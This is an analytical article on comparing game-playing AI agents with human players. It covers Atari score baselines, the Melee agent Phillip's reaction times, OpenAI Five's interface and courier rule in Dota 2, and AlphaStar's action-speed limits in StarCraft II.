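The network that averaged 16,673 gets 124 percent. Both are superhuman by the usual convention, although the first one failed in most of its games.

The baseline was not very demanding. DeepMind had taken it from a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played for at most five minutes at a time. Toromanoff and colleagues call it a beginner's score and propose replacing it with the human world record. Measured against the Q*bert record of 2,400,000, the two networks get 11 percent and 0.7 percent.

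Other games are like Q*bert. On the old scale, the median world record is about 4,400 percent, which means the record holder beat random play by 44 times as much as the tester did. The mean is 99,300 percent, mostly because of Video Pinball, where the record is 89 million and the tester beat random play by only about 1,900 points. Toromanoff and colleagues prefer the median because a game in which the tester did badly can heavily affect the mean.

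Different time limits also made scores hard to compare. Many later papers let agents play for 30 minutes, six times as long as the tester. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies and its score grows steadily, so the longer limit multiplies the score by about six without any improvement in play. The limit also hides differences between good agents, because they all reach it with nearly the same score.

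A time limit has the opposite effect when agents are compared with world records, because people often played for hours to set them. Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit and stopped a game only if the agent went five minutes without a reward. Their agent, Rainbow-IQN, then beat the record in four games, up from one under the 30-minute limit. In three of the four, Asteroids, Atlantis and Defender, it was still playing after 100 hours.

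Rainbow-IQN's median score was only 3.1 percent of the way from random play to the human world record. Rainbow, the earlier agent on which it was based, had a median of about 200 percent on the old scale, where 100 percent was a human tester's score, and 4.2 percent on the new one. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under the rules that Machado and colleagues recommend, its median fell from 4.2 to 2.6 percent. These rules include using sticky actions, allowing all 18 actions in every game, and letting training games continue after the agent loses its first life. The drop was almost as large as the gap between Rainbow and the much older DQN under equal conditions, so a change of setup could hide several years of progress or be mistaken for it.

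A world record is a harsh standard, however, because it is the best single game by anyone who ever submitted a score, whereas an agent's result is an average over many games. An agent well below the record may still be better than almost everybody. It is reasonable to call an agent "superhuman" if it beats the record and misleading if it only beats a tester with two hours of practice, but neither baseline measures the wide range of skill between them.

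In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first agent to exceed the old baseline in all 57 games of the standard set. Ecoffet and colleagues, who published results for their own agent, Go-Explore, at about the same time, objected that DeepMind had tested Agent57 under easier, mostly deterministic conditions. Go-Explore beat average human scores with sticky actions in all eleven of the difficult games they focused on. But without extra information, it beat the world record listed by Toromanoff and colleagues only in Centipede. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that agents were still far from superhuman, and that a superhuman agent should also learn as efficiently as a person.

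### Atari after the records

Learning speed has since become a central concern. The popular Atari 100k test gives an agent 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play per game, which is close to the tester's practice time. Under this limit, the agents BBF (2023) and EfficientZero V2 (2024) both averaged more than 200 percent of the old human baseline, but their medians were much closer to 100 percent. DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, was tested both on Atari 100k and with the traditional 200 million frames.

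The current version of the ALE uses sticky actions by default, with the same probability of 0.25, but researchers often turn them off for Atari 100k. Agents in that benchmark get only two hours of experience, so they have less opportunity to memorise a game than the Brute had, but their scores still don't show how well they would cope with small delays. Researchers also still use the human-normalised score, with the tester's results as the baseline.

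John Carmack's company Keen Technologies has gone further in removing the emulator's advantages. In 2025 he presented a system in which a camera films the screen of a physical console and motors move the joystick. The agent can't restore a saved game, and it has to handle the delays from the camera and motors.

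## Super Smash Bros. Melee: an agent with faster-than-human reactions

Unlike Carmack's system, an agent connected directly to a game can see and act almost without delay, which is a large advantage in a fighting game. Nintendo released Super Smash Bros. Melee for the GameCube in 2001, and the game has a long-standing tournament scene. Each of two characters tries to knock the other out of bounds. The more damage a character has taken, the farther a hit sends it. In tournaments, the first player to score four knockouts wins the game.

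*Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) described a neural network, nicknamed Phillip, that outscored ten highly ranked players. Phillip received each character's position, velocity and current action from the game's memory rather than from the screen. The researchers expected a network trained on images to do about as well, because the screen shows most of the same information, but they did not test this.

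In other ways Phillip's interface was worse than a person's. Phillip received no information about projectiles, so the researchers chose Captain Falcon, who has none. Phillip could use only 54 commands (nine stick positions, each with one of five buttons or none), while skilled players also use precise stick angles.

Melee runs at 60 frames per second, and Phillip chose an action on every second frame. The researchers would have preferred it to act less often, to be closer to human play, but some characters can make a low jump only if the player releases the button within two frames.

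### Training and results

The agents earned one point for a knockout, lost one for being knocked out, and gained or lost a little for dealing or taking damage. They first trained against the game's built-in computer player, and two learning methods could beat it at its hardest setting. Actor-critic agents, which directly adjust how likely they are to take each action, learned to attack and counterattack much as people do. Q-learning agents, which estimate the future reward of each action, learned to exploit the computer player by standing near the edge and letting it begin a two-part attack. The first part hit, but the second missed and carried the computer player off the stage. The researchers estimated that neither kind of agent would have challenged even a low-level tournament player.

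They then trained an actor-critic network through self-play, running 50 or more emulators at once. After two weeks, they took the agent to two major tournaments and invited professionals to play against it. Everyone used Captain Falcon on the Battlefield stage. The network was small enough to run on a four-year-old laptop, according to Quartz's *A Super Smash Bros-playing AI has taught itself*.

Phillip outscored each of the ten ranked players that Firoiu and his co-authors list, by 65 knockouts to 36 in total. The individual results are weak evidence that it was the better player. It beat S2J, the highest-ranked of them, by 4 to 2, and an equally good player would do at least that well about a third of the time. The total is more convincing. If each knockout were equally likely to go either way, Phillip would score 65 or more of the 101 less than 0.5% of the time. MIT CSAIL announced in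 *AI beats pros at Super Smash Bros* that the system could "beat the world's top players", which was generous because the opponents were ranked between 16th and 70th.

### Reacting instead of predicting

Firoiu and colleagues acknowledged that the main criticism of Phillip was its reaction time of two frames (33 milliseconds). *At Human Speed*, the follow-up paper, takes 12 frames (200 milliseconds) as the shortest plausible human reaction time and 15 frames (250 milliseconds) as the average.

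One of Captain Falcon's standing kicks, the forward tilt, shows how much this matters. According to *SSBM/Captain Falcon*, a page from a fighting-game wiki, the kick can first hit on frame 9 and remains dangerous for three frames. Suppose the opponent is within range when it begins on frame 1:

- Phillip can respond on frame 3, six frames before the kick can hit.
- A very fast person can respond on frame 13, two frames after the danger has passed.
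- An average person can respond on frame 16.

People therefore have to decide whether to block, retreat or attack before they see the kick, based on what they expect the opponent to do. Phillip can choose its response after the kick starts. Playing against it is like playing rock-paper-scissors against someone who sees your hand before choosing. Players generally can't cancel an attack once it has begun, so knowing which attack has started remains useful to Phillip for the rest of the move.

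Firoiu and colleagues replied that Captain Falcon is perhaps the popular character least able to exploit fast reactions, because his attacks take around 15 frames to become active. Many other characters have attacks that take half as long, and some can hit on the next frame. This reply is only partly convincing, because some of his attacks are faster. His forward tilt takes 9 frames, and SmashWiki, a fan encyclopaedia, lists a start-up of 5 frames for an upward kick he performs in the air. Firoiu and colleagues also considered only Phillip's own attacks. Phillip's opponents were playing Captain Falcon too, and his slower moves gave Phillip more time to defend itself.

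Fast reactions can be enough for a program to beat people without learning. *At Human Speed* mentions a hand-written program that plays almost perfectly against people in a limited setting where it can fully use its reactions. Phillip's results are good evidence that self-play can produce a strong player with one character on one stage, but not that Phillip could predict what people would do, because it could often win without predicting anything.

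### The crouching opponent

One player found that when he crouched at the edge of the stage, Phillip did not attack and eventually fell off the other side. Firoiu told Digital Trends that this was evidence that agents trained in simulation might behave unexpectedly in the real world.

The researchers hypothesized that Phillip had never encountered an opponent who did this because it had trained only against old copies of itself. A beginner who understood the aim of the game would walk over and hit the crouching character. Phillip didn't, which suggests that it had learned good responses to familiar situations but lacked a general understanding of the game that it could apply to a new one. Its fast reactions didn't help because the opponent wasn't doing anything to react to.

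Firoiu and colleagues then trained six networks, each with a different character, against one another, and these did not show the same weakness. New networks trained against the six also failed to find a simple trick that beat them, so the researchers tentatively considered the problem solved. But a person had found the original weakness, and a network's failure to find another doesn't show that a person would fail too.

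### Why delay makes learning harder

In 2017, Firoiu and colleagues trained agents with delayed actions, giving each agent several recent frames and its own recent actions as input. The agents' performance dropped sharply at delays of around six to ten frames, well short of a human delay. The researchers suspected that slower reactions were only part of the reason, since a longer gap between an action and its reward also makes it harder for an agent to learn which action earned the reward.

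In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum delayed the agent's actions with a queue. Each new action joined the back, and the game carried out the one at the front. They found that longer queues greatly reduced the performance of a standard learning method against Melee's built-in computer player. The same happened in five of six Atari games, while results in Ms. Pac-Man were mixed.

The agent has to choose an action without knowing what the situation will be when the action takes effect. This is difficult because a Melee character can be in any of more than 300 animation states, such as jumping, rolling or being stunned, and a good action in one may be useless in another. Small errors in position can also determine whether an attack hits or misses.

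The agent can see which actions are in the queue, but this greatly increases the number of situations it has to learn about. With 54 possible actions and seven places in the queue, each game state has 54⁷ (about 1.3 trillion) versions.

### Predicting the present

People also act on slightly old information, and psychological experiments suggest that the brain compensates by predicting where moving objects are now. This helps explain how tennis players return fast serves. The researchers gave their agent a similar ability by training a second network, P, to predict the next game state from the current state and the agent's action.

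Suppose the agent observes state s₀ while actions a₁, a₂ and a₃ are waiting in the queue. It runs P three times:

s₁ = P(s₀, a₁)

s₂ = P(s₁, a₂)

s₃ = P(s₂, a₃)

The agent then chooses its next action for s₃, the predicted state in which the game will carry out that action. Training improves P by comparing its predictions with what happened. The agent has access to its own queued actions, but not to what the opponent will do in the meantime. P models the opponent as part of the game, so it has to learn from experience how opponents usually behave.

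The researchers also changed how the agent learned from rewards, ignoring any that arrived before an action took effect, since the action could not have caused them.

Prediction did not help against the built-in computer player, which was easy to exploit, and the extra network slowed training. But when agents with a 12-frame delay trained against one another, the agent that predicted the whole delay clearly beat one that predicted half of it and one that made no predictions.

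The researchers then tested their agents against Professor Pro, the top player in the United Kingdom, who ranked 41st internationally. The games followed the tournament format of four knockouts.

| Delay | Prediction | Days of training | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 frames (200 ms) | No | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 12 frames (200 ms) | Yes | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 14 frames (233 ms) | Yes | 10 | 2 | 5 |

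*At Human Speed* describes the predictive agents as close to even with Professor Pro. They won 5 of 15 games, which is consistent with equal skill but also with Professor Pro being clearly better. If each knockout is an independent contest, a player who wins a third of these games scores about 42 percent of the knockouts. The 2017 agent had scored 62 percent against Gravy, who was also ranked 41st at the time. The comparison is rough because the opponents and training differed, but it suggests that Phillip's fast reactions had contributed a lot to its results.

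The five wins are nevertheless better evidence of skill at predicting an opponent than any of Phillip's wins. An agent with a 12-frame delay can't react to a forward tilt in time to block it, so it has to anticipate the kick, as a person does. It still had the advantages of exact information from the game's memory and a delay slightly shorter than the average human reaction time. It also made 1,800 decisions a minute, whereas even top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400 actions. The researchers could not test an 18-frame delay against people because the agent's repeated predictions took too long to keep up with the game.

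### Later Melee agents

Later agents began with imitation learning from matches that players had recorded with Slippi, a set of Melee tools. *Project Nabla* (2022) then used self-play to improve its agent, which played with a delay of only two frames, compared with the project's estimate of about 18 frames for human reaction time. In *Project Nabla writeup* (2022), its developer acknowledges that the agent could abuse its reaction time. Learning from people may give an agent habits suited to human speed, but further training can replace them if the setup rewards faster play.

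Firoiu's own successor to Phillip is also called Slippi-AI. He wrote in *Slippi-AI*, under the username vladfi1, that imitation made it play much more like a human. At first he was reluctant to release trained agents in case people used them in online matches. He has since released many, with delays of 18, 21 or 24 frames, so their reactions are slower than the human average given in *At Human Speed*.

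The newest results come from *Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026). Its developers trained two networks on about 840,000 recorded matches, then improved them through reinforcement learning. Each network can play all 26 characters. The smaller one won 240 of 244 games against fourteen Slippi-AI agents. In each game, both sides used the same character, chosen from those the Slippi-AI agent had been built to play. But Faynt had no added delay, because its developers wanted the strongest possible player, and they say they have not isolated how much the difference in delay contributed.

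Faynt also played a Slippi-AI agent without a delay, which Slippi-AI's developers had supplied privately. The smaller Faynt network won all 68 games, so it did not need faster reactions than its opponent to win. The larger one won 58 of 68, or 85 percent, compared with 61 percent against the delayed agents. This doesn't show that delay is harmless, because the undelayed agent was also trained differently and may have been weaker in other ways.

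Faynt also played seven undelayed agents from the original Phillip project. The smaller network won all 238 games and the larger one won 234. These results show progress since 2017 much more clearly than the matches against delayed opponents, because both sides could react at superhuman speed.

All of these benchmark games were between programs, so they can't show how Faynt would do against a professional or how well it would play at human speed. Janati and colleagues suggest training a single network with an adjustable delay, which would let researchers compare its play at different reaction times.

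## Dota 2: direct access to game data and five invulnerable couriers

Like Phillip, OpenAI's agents for the team game Dota 2 read the game's data directly and at first reacted faster than any person. They also trained under an altered rule, which led to their best-known style of play.

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Computer-controlled units called creeps march towards the enemy base, past defensive towers. Players earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and spend the gold on items. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Each team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A typical game takes about 45 minutes.

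### The one-on-one bot

OpenAI began with a one-on-one version of the game, in which a player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower. In August 2017 its bot beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 at The International, the biggest Dota 2 tournament of the year. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) also lists wins against other leading professionals, including 10–0 against Arteezy. The bot received exact data about the heroes and creeps and reacted in 67 milliseconds.

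In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, Irpan (2017) doubted that actions per minute mattered much, because each player controls only one character. He thought a computer's advantage lay in moving precisely and knowing every unit's exact health. If an opponent has 60 points of health left and the next attack will remove 65, a player who knows both numbers doesn't have to guess whether to attack.

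OpenAI then invited people at the tournament to beat the bot by any means, and they played more than 1,000 games against it. Some won by getting dozens of creeps to chase them around the map until the bot's tower fell. Others bought two items that made them faster than the bot, killed it early and used that advantage to kill it again. Exact data and quick reactions did not protect the bot from tactics it had never encountered in training, just as they had not helped Phillip against the crouching player.

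### What OpenAI Five could see

OpenAI Five, the version for full teams, used five copies of one neural network, each controlling one hero. It learned through self-play, playing 80 percent of its games against its current self and 20 percent against earlier versions. The game runs at 30 frames per second, and the agents received an observation and chose an action every fourth frame.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes each observation as a list of about 16,000 values. The list gave the exact position, movement speed and attack damage of up to 189 units, and their health at each of the last 16 observations. For heroes, it also gave their items and the time until each ability would be ready again. Hand-written code estimated a few values that the game does not display, such as the time since a unit's last attack.

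The agents received no data about areas their team couldn't see, but they received all their data at once, 7.5 times a second, whereas a person has to look up most of it piece by piece.

Berner and colleagues used this interface because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computing power the project needed. They acknowledge the difference from human play but do not believe that it introduced "significant bias when benchmarking against human players". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, defended the interface in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). He argued that map awareness is a basic skill for people too, since they can scroll around the map and see a small summary of it on the screen.

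The agents also lacked some information that people had. Until mid-2018 they received no data about shrapnel zones, areas where projectiles rain down on enemies. They learned to walk out of a zone when their health began to fall, but not to avoid entering it.

Critics thought the interface mattered much more. Canaan and colleagues cite a Motherboard article that compared OpenAI Five to a whole team with telepathy and programmable mice, a device that had already got human players disqualified from tournaments. The AI researcher Mike Cook viewed the project positively overall, but in a comment quoted by gwern he described the agents as having "human-comparable reaction time, but superhuman information processing". Fogged, who played against the agents, made a similar point in PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*. He said that human teams often hesitate before a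 fight because they aren't sure which side is stronger, while the agents "would just instantly know".

The critics have the better argument. OpenAI's reasons explain why it chose the interface, but they don't show that the interface had little effect on the results, and Berner and colleagues report no experiment that would. OpenAI could have run one without drawing the game on a screen, by limiting the data to one part of the map at a time and making the agents choose which part, much as DeepMind did when it gave its StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, a camera to move. But OpenAI Five had direct access to the full list in all its matches, so how much that access contributed to its wins is unknown.

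### From 80 to 200 milliseconds

When OpenAI (2018) introduced OpenAI Five in June 2018, it gave the average reaction time as 80 milliseconds. Brockman explained the calculation to The Register. An event could happen up to three frames before the next observation, or 1.5 frames on average, and the agents could respond one frame after that observation. The average delay was therefore 2.5 frames of 33 milliseconds each, or about 82 milliseconds.

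In July, OpenAI raised the agents' reaction time to 200 milliseconds. It said it had not seen "evidence of changes in gameplay", because the agents' strength came more from teamwork and coordination than from reflexes.

The final system had an average reaction time of 217 milliseconds. The game kept running for four more frames while the network worked out its response to an observation, which also saved computing power. An action could therefore come five, six, seven or eight frames after an event:

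(5 + 6 + 7 + 8) / 4 = 6.5 frames

6.5 × 33.3 milliseconds = 217 milliseconds

That is slightly faster than the human average in laboratory tests, and Berner and colleagues suggest that people are probably even slower during a game of Dota.

OpenAI's statement about the July change is plausible, because choosing where and when to fight matters more in a long team game than in a Melee duel. But OpenAI gave no win rates from before and after the change, so its statement is weaker evidence than a switch-off test.

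A person can respond in 250 milliseconds to something they are watching, but OpenAI Five responded just as quickly to an event anywhere its team could see, a difference the average also leaves out. This may be why some of its actions still looked superhuman. Canaan and colleagues report that Cook saw the agents interrupt spells and combine powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people, even with the 200-millisecond delay. By 2019, Irpan found the reactions more believable and thought a human could have made the same plays, though with great difficulty.

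### A courier for every hero

In Dota 2, a courier carries items from the shop to the heroes, so the heroes don't have to leave the fighting to collect them. In the normal game at the time, all five players on a team shared one courier, which opponents could kill. The best teams hunt the enemy's courier because its death stops deliveries for a few minutes, according to Engadget's *AI isn't good enough to beat the best 'Dota 2' players*.

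For the Benchmark, a public match in San Francisco on 5 August 2018, OpenAI used a simpler rule that gave each hero its own invulnerable courier. Players were not to use couriers for scouting or absorbing attacks. OpenAI said the match's restrictions covered parts of the game that it had not yet integrated into its system.

Both teams had five invulnerable couriers, but the agents had only ever played under this rule, training on up to 180 years of games a day. The human players had learned the game with a single courier that could die.

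The network did not control the couriers. One hand-written script steered them, while another bought a new healing item whenever a hero used one up, until a certain point in the game. Together with self-play, this would have encouraged constant attack in the following way:

1. A hero attacks and loses health as the enemy fights back.
2. With a shared courier, the hero may have to wait for healing items, because four other heroes need deliveries and the enemy may kill the courier on the way. If its health gets too low, it has to abandon the attack and recover.
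3. With its own courier, the hero can heal where it stands. The script buys a replacement item and the courier brings it, with no risk of interception.
4. The hero goes on attacking. It earns rewards for gold, experience and damage to towers that it would have missed while recovering, so the learning rule makes attacking more likely.
5. In self-play the other team has the same supply of healing items. A team that retreats loses ground to one that stays, which gives both teams a further reason to stay.

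Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hero has to heal after every two minutes of fighting and the trip to base and back takes one minute. The hero can then fight for two minutes in every three, so a team of five has an average of 3.3 heroes at the front. If couriers constantly deliver healing items, all five can stay. A rule about deliveries could therefore change the strength of an attack.

OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) confirms the main part of this explanation. It says that the extra couriers "led Five to develop its signature high-pressure playstyle", because constant deliveries of healing items let the heroes keep attacking towards the enemy's base. Berner and colleagues think the choice of rewards probably also influenced the agents' style.

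At the Benchmark, OpenAI Five played five commentators and former professionals who ranked in the top 0.05 percent of players. It won the first two games in under 25 minutes each. Merlini, one of the five, told PC Gamer that he had not expected the agents to attack so deep in his team's territory, and that they did so to him as soon as the first creeps met.

In the second game, his team-mate MoonMeander was about to kill a hero called Lion when a courier arrived with a healing salve, which Lion used immediately. "No way a human could have done that," MoonMeander said. The network had decided to use the salve at once, but it had not timed the delivery, because a script controlled the courier.

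### The International 2018

Many viewers complained that games with five couriers did not feel like real Dota. On 18 August, four days before its first match at The International, OpenAI changed its training to give each team one courier, which opponents could kill. It expected the agents to play worse for a while but thought the games would be more exciting.

The agents had little time to adapt. Berner and colleagues record that OpenAI Five had completed 84,432 rounds of training before the switch and 91,471 by 26 August, three days after its second match. At least 92 percent of its training before the matches was therefore with five couriers.

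OpenAI Five lost both matches. The Brazilian professional team paiN Gaming beat it in 52 minutes on 22 August, and a team of Chinese stars beat it in 46 minutes the next day.

Too much else had changed since the Benchmark to tell what caused these losses, although the matches resemble a switch-off test in that the agents had lost an advantage and had barely retrained. Among other changes, the opponents were much stronger. OpenAI counted paiN Gaming among the top 18 teams in the world, and the Chinese players had won an average of about $1 million each in prize money.

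The way heroes were chosen had changed too. At the Benchmark, OpenAI Five had drafted its own heroes for the first two games, using its predictions of which line-ups would win. According to OpenAI (2018), its predicted chance of winning was 95 percent after the first draft and 76 percent after the second. For the third game, the audience deliberately gave it a bad line-up, and it lost after predicting a 2.9 percent chance of winning. At The International, a third party chose the heroes for both teams, so OpenAI Five no longer had the advantage of drafting its own.

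OpenAI had also made several other changes at about the same time. It moved to a new version of Dota 2 on 17 August. On the same day as the courier change, it removed some observations that Berner and colleagues call "cheating", in their own quotation marks, but do not explain. In the last few days the team repeatedly changed the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step of training. The Register's *Game over, machines* reports that, between the two matches, engineers reduced the rewards for things like killing heroes and collecting gold, hoping that the agents would concentrate on winning.

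OpenAI did not believe the courier change had caused the losses. It thought the agents needed more training and bug fixes, and it wanted to replace the remaining hand-written scripts. A private match on 9 August supports its view. OpenAI Five played three games against the professional team Team Secret, with five couriers and a draft. It won the first in 17 minutes and lost the other two. Three games are a small sample, but they show that strong professionals could beat OpenAI Five while it still had the extra couriers.

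Synced's *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (2018), which includes interviews with the researchers, says that the change "degraded performance". Susan Zhang, one of the researchers, told Synced that the agents needed more training time than the team could give them. This is compatible with OpenAI's view, because the change could have weakened the agents without deciding either match.

Accounts of the matches do not settle the question. Cook thought having fewer couriers had made the agents less aggressive against paiN Gaming. The agents twice went to fight Roshan, a powerful monster that drops a valuable item, and gave up part of their base to do so. The Register found them more aggressive in the second match, but by then the engineers had changed the rewards. According to Synced, the agents killed more heroes than their opponents in both matches and won most of the team fights. The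 agents' worst mistakes were in longer-term decisions, such as which items to buy and where to place wards, objects that reveal hidden parts of the map.

The network's predictions of its chances of winning don't help either. gwern quotes Brockman as saying they had become unreliable, probably because the team had stopped training that part of the network.

OpenAI could have isolated the effect of the couriers by having the Benchmark version play the same opponents under both courier rules, with comparable line-ups. Playing it against a copy of itself would not have worked, because both copies would have lost the extra couriers and each would still have won about half the games.

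### The win over OG

OpenAI kept the single courier and continued training. The table shows the results against strong human teams that Berner and colleagues list, from the Benchmark onwards.

| Date | Opponent | Couriers per team | Won | Lost | Length of games in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | Five | 2 | 1 | 22, 25, 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Five | 1 | 2 | 17, 49, 39 |
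| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and Chinese stars | One | 0 | 2 | 52, 46 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | One | 3 | 0 | 49, 48, 32 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | One | 4 | 0 | 24, 25, 28, 26 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | One | 3 | 0 | 17, 32, 28 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | One | 2 | 0 | 38, 21 |

OG had won The International in 2018, so this was the first time an AI system had beaten the reigning world champions of an esport. OpenAI (2019) attributes the improvement since The International to training with eight times as much computing power. By then the agents had played about 45,000 years of Dota, compared with 10,000 before the losses. They won 99.9 percent of games against the version from The International, although OpenAI notes that the older version had not trained on the edition of Dota 2 used for the comparison.

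Some restrictions still applied when the agents played OG. Both teams chose from 17 heroes, while the normal game had 117. Scripts still bought the agents' items and steered their courier. The rules also excluded items that let a player control several units at once, including those that create illusory copies of a hero.

Berner and colleagues say they left these items out to avoid extra technical work. The Benchmark players had heard that OpenAI was instead worried about the agents controlling several units better than any human could. Merlini thought the restriction helped the agents, because they never had to work out which heroes were real.

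With more training, the agents played more like people. They gave a larger share of the gold to their strongest heroes, and they avoided fights and collected resources when they were behind. They still moved heroes around the map more than human teams do and were more willing to attack with a badly injured hero. Their quick wins over Alliance and OG show that they no longer needed five couriers to finish a game in about 20 minutes. But they also had a larger network and much more training by then, so the results cannot show how much the old courier rule helped them in August 2018.

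Soon afterwards, OpenAI ran something closer to a retraining test, though for a different purpose. During the project it had repeatedly changed the network and the game without restarting training, and it wanted to know how well this had worked. It trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final environment, where each team had one courier from the beginning. After two months, and with about a fifth of the computing power, Rerun won more than 98 percent of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five.

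An agent could therefore reach at least the level that beat OG without training with five couriers. This is good evidence about the final agents' skill under the single-courier rule, though Rerun's results came from games against other programs. It is weaker evidence about the Benchmark agents, which had far less training than the final ones. Rerun had the same direct access to game data as OpenAI Five, so it did not test the effect of that access.

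The two wins over OG are weaker evidence that OpenAI Five was better than every human team. Irpan noted that a ranking at the time placed OG 11th in the world, but he expected more training would let OpenAI Five beat the teams above it. OG's N0tail thought people would catch up. He said after the match that his team would win at least one game out of five, and would start winning "very very reliably" if it could play 50.

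### The public games

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five to find out whether unusual tactics could beat the agents consistently, as they had beaten the one-on-one bot. OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. It won 7,215, or 99.4 percent, and lost 42 games to 29 teams.

The wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some of them as soon as the teams had chosen their heroes. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins because people often leave a game they expect to lose, but acknowledge that a few players probably left for technical or personal reasons. OpenAI Five won 4,075 of the other 4,117 games, or 99.0 percent, so excluding the abandoned games makes little difference to the overall result.

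However, the losses were unevenly spread. Canaan and colleagues report that one team won ten games in a row. Even a team with a 50 percent chance of winning each game would win all ten games in a given series less than once in a thousand attempts. That team had probably found a way of playing that OpenAI Five could not handle, and the agents could not learn from their defeats during the event as a human team would have.

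## StarCraft II: AlphaStar's view of the map and its bursts of speed

Like OpenAI Five, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent AlphaStar began with direct access to the game's data. DeepMind then trained versions with a narrower view of the game and, later, a much lower speed limit.

StarCraft II is usually a contest between two players. Each starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings, research and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with its own units. They have to manage their economy ("macro") and control individual units ("micro") at the same time, in real time, for about ten minutes.

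The screen shows only part of the map, so players constantly move their view, called the camera, and use a small overview map to follow the rest. Enemy units stay hidden unless a player's own units are near enough to see them. Speed also matters a great deal. Players measure it in actions per minute (APM), and professionals average several hundred.

### Ten wins in December 2018

DeepMind's article *AlphaStar* (January 2019) reports that the agent beat two professionals in December 2018, each by five games to none. The first, Dario Wünsch (TLO), specialises in Zerg but had to play Protoss because AlphaStar had trained only for Protoss-against-Protoss games on a single map. A week later AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), one of the world's ten strongest Protoss players.

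Instead of a screen image, AlphaStar received a list of units with their positions, health and other properties. The list covered everything its own units could see anywhere on the map. AlphaStar gave orders by naming units and coordinates, so it could not misclick. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, said that DeepMind had left out the camera mainly to save computing power. A game took AlphaStar about 1,000 moves without a camera and would have taken two or three times as many with one.

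The agent first learned by imitating recorded human games, which made it about as good as a "gold" league StarCraft player, well below professional level. DeepMind then set up a league of agents that trained against one another and against earlier versions, and used a different agent for each game against a professional. Irpan (2019), in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, says the agents that beat TLO had trained for about seven days after the imitation stage, and those that beat MaNa for 14.

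DeepMind attributed the wins to "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making" rather than to faster clicking, faster reactions or the interface. It said AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. DeepMind had also trained a version with a camera, which did almost as well in games against other agents.

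AlphaStar's reaction time probably did not give it a large advantage. David Silver, another of the project's leaders, explained that AlphaStar looked at the game every 250 milliseconds on average, and that choosing an action and exchanging data with the game took another 100. Since an event can happen at any point between two looks, the average delay would be about 225 milliseconds if the looks were evenly spaced, which is still close to a person's reaction time.

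The averages for actions per minute are much weaker evidence. In a note added five days after publishing its article, DeepMind said that TLO's figure was high because of how he used rapid-fire keys. It also conceded that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

### What the speed limits allowed

AlphaStar had four speed limits, each covering a different length of time. Vinyals said DeepMind had based them on human statistics and consulted TLO and Blizzard, the game's developer. The software ignored any action that exceeded a limit.

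| Period | Limit in APM | Actions allowed in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

None of these limits controlled how AlphaStar spread its actions within a five-second period. It could use all 50 in one second and then wait for four:

50 actions in one second × 60 = 3,000 actions per minute

AlphaStar could repeat this burst every ten seconds without breaking a limit. Any 15 seconds would contain at most 100 actions, any 30 seconds 150, and any minute 300. Its average would be 300 APM, well below MaNa's, even though every action came in a burst that no person could match.

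AlphaStar probably never reached 3,000 actions per minute. Its network needed about 50 milliseconds to choose an action, so if it chose them one at a time, it could choose about 1,200 a minute. The game's counter sometimes showed more than 1,500, but it can count a single command several times.

### Bursts in battle

The fight that drew the most criticism came in the fourth game against MaNa. AlphaStar had an army of Stalkers, units that can teleport a short distance with an ability called Blink. MaNa had Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers easily. AlphaStar attacked from three sides at once and controlled its groups so precisely that it won anyway. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, an article on the StarCraft site TL.net, compared some of AlphaStar's flanking attacks and its use of Blink to those of bots with inhuman speed.

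Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten Stalkers are fighting and the enemy destroys one every two seconds, so that only five are left after ten seconds. If the player instead teleports each Stalker away just before it dies and then brings it back into the fight behind the others, all ten could still be shooting. Each rescue requires picking one damaged unit out of a crowd at the right moment. A person could do this for a few units, but not on three parts of the map at once, because the camera shows only one of them.

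MaNa thought AlphaStar had won through its mechanics. He said it came out ahead whenever the two armies were similar in size, and that the games had involved few crucial decisions.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, tried to measure the difference in speed between AlphaStar and professional players for the research group AI Impacts. He asked StarCraft fans which professionals were the fastest, collected 15 tournament games involving at least one of them, and compared these with AlphaStar's five games against MaNa. Using software that reads recorded games, he found the five seconds in which each player's actions per minute (APM) were highest, along with several other five-second periods of fighting. He watched each period to judge whether the player was mainly fighting.

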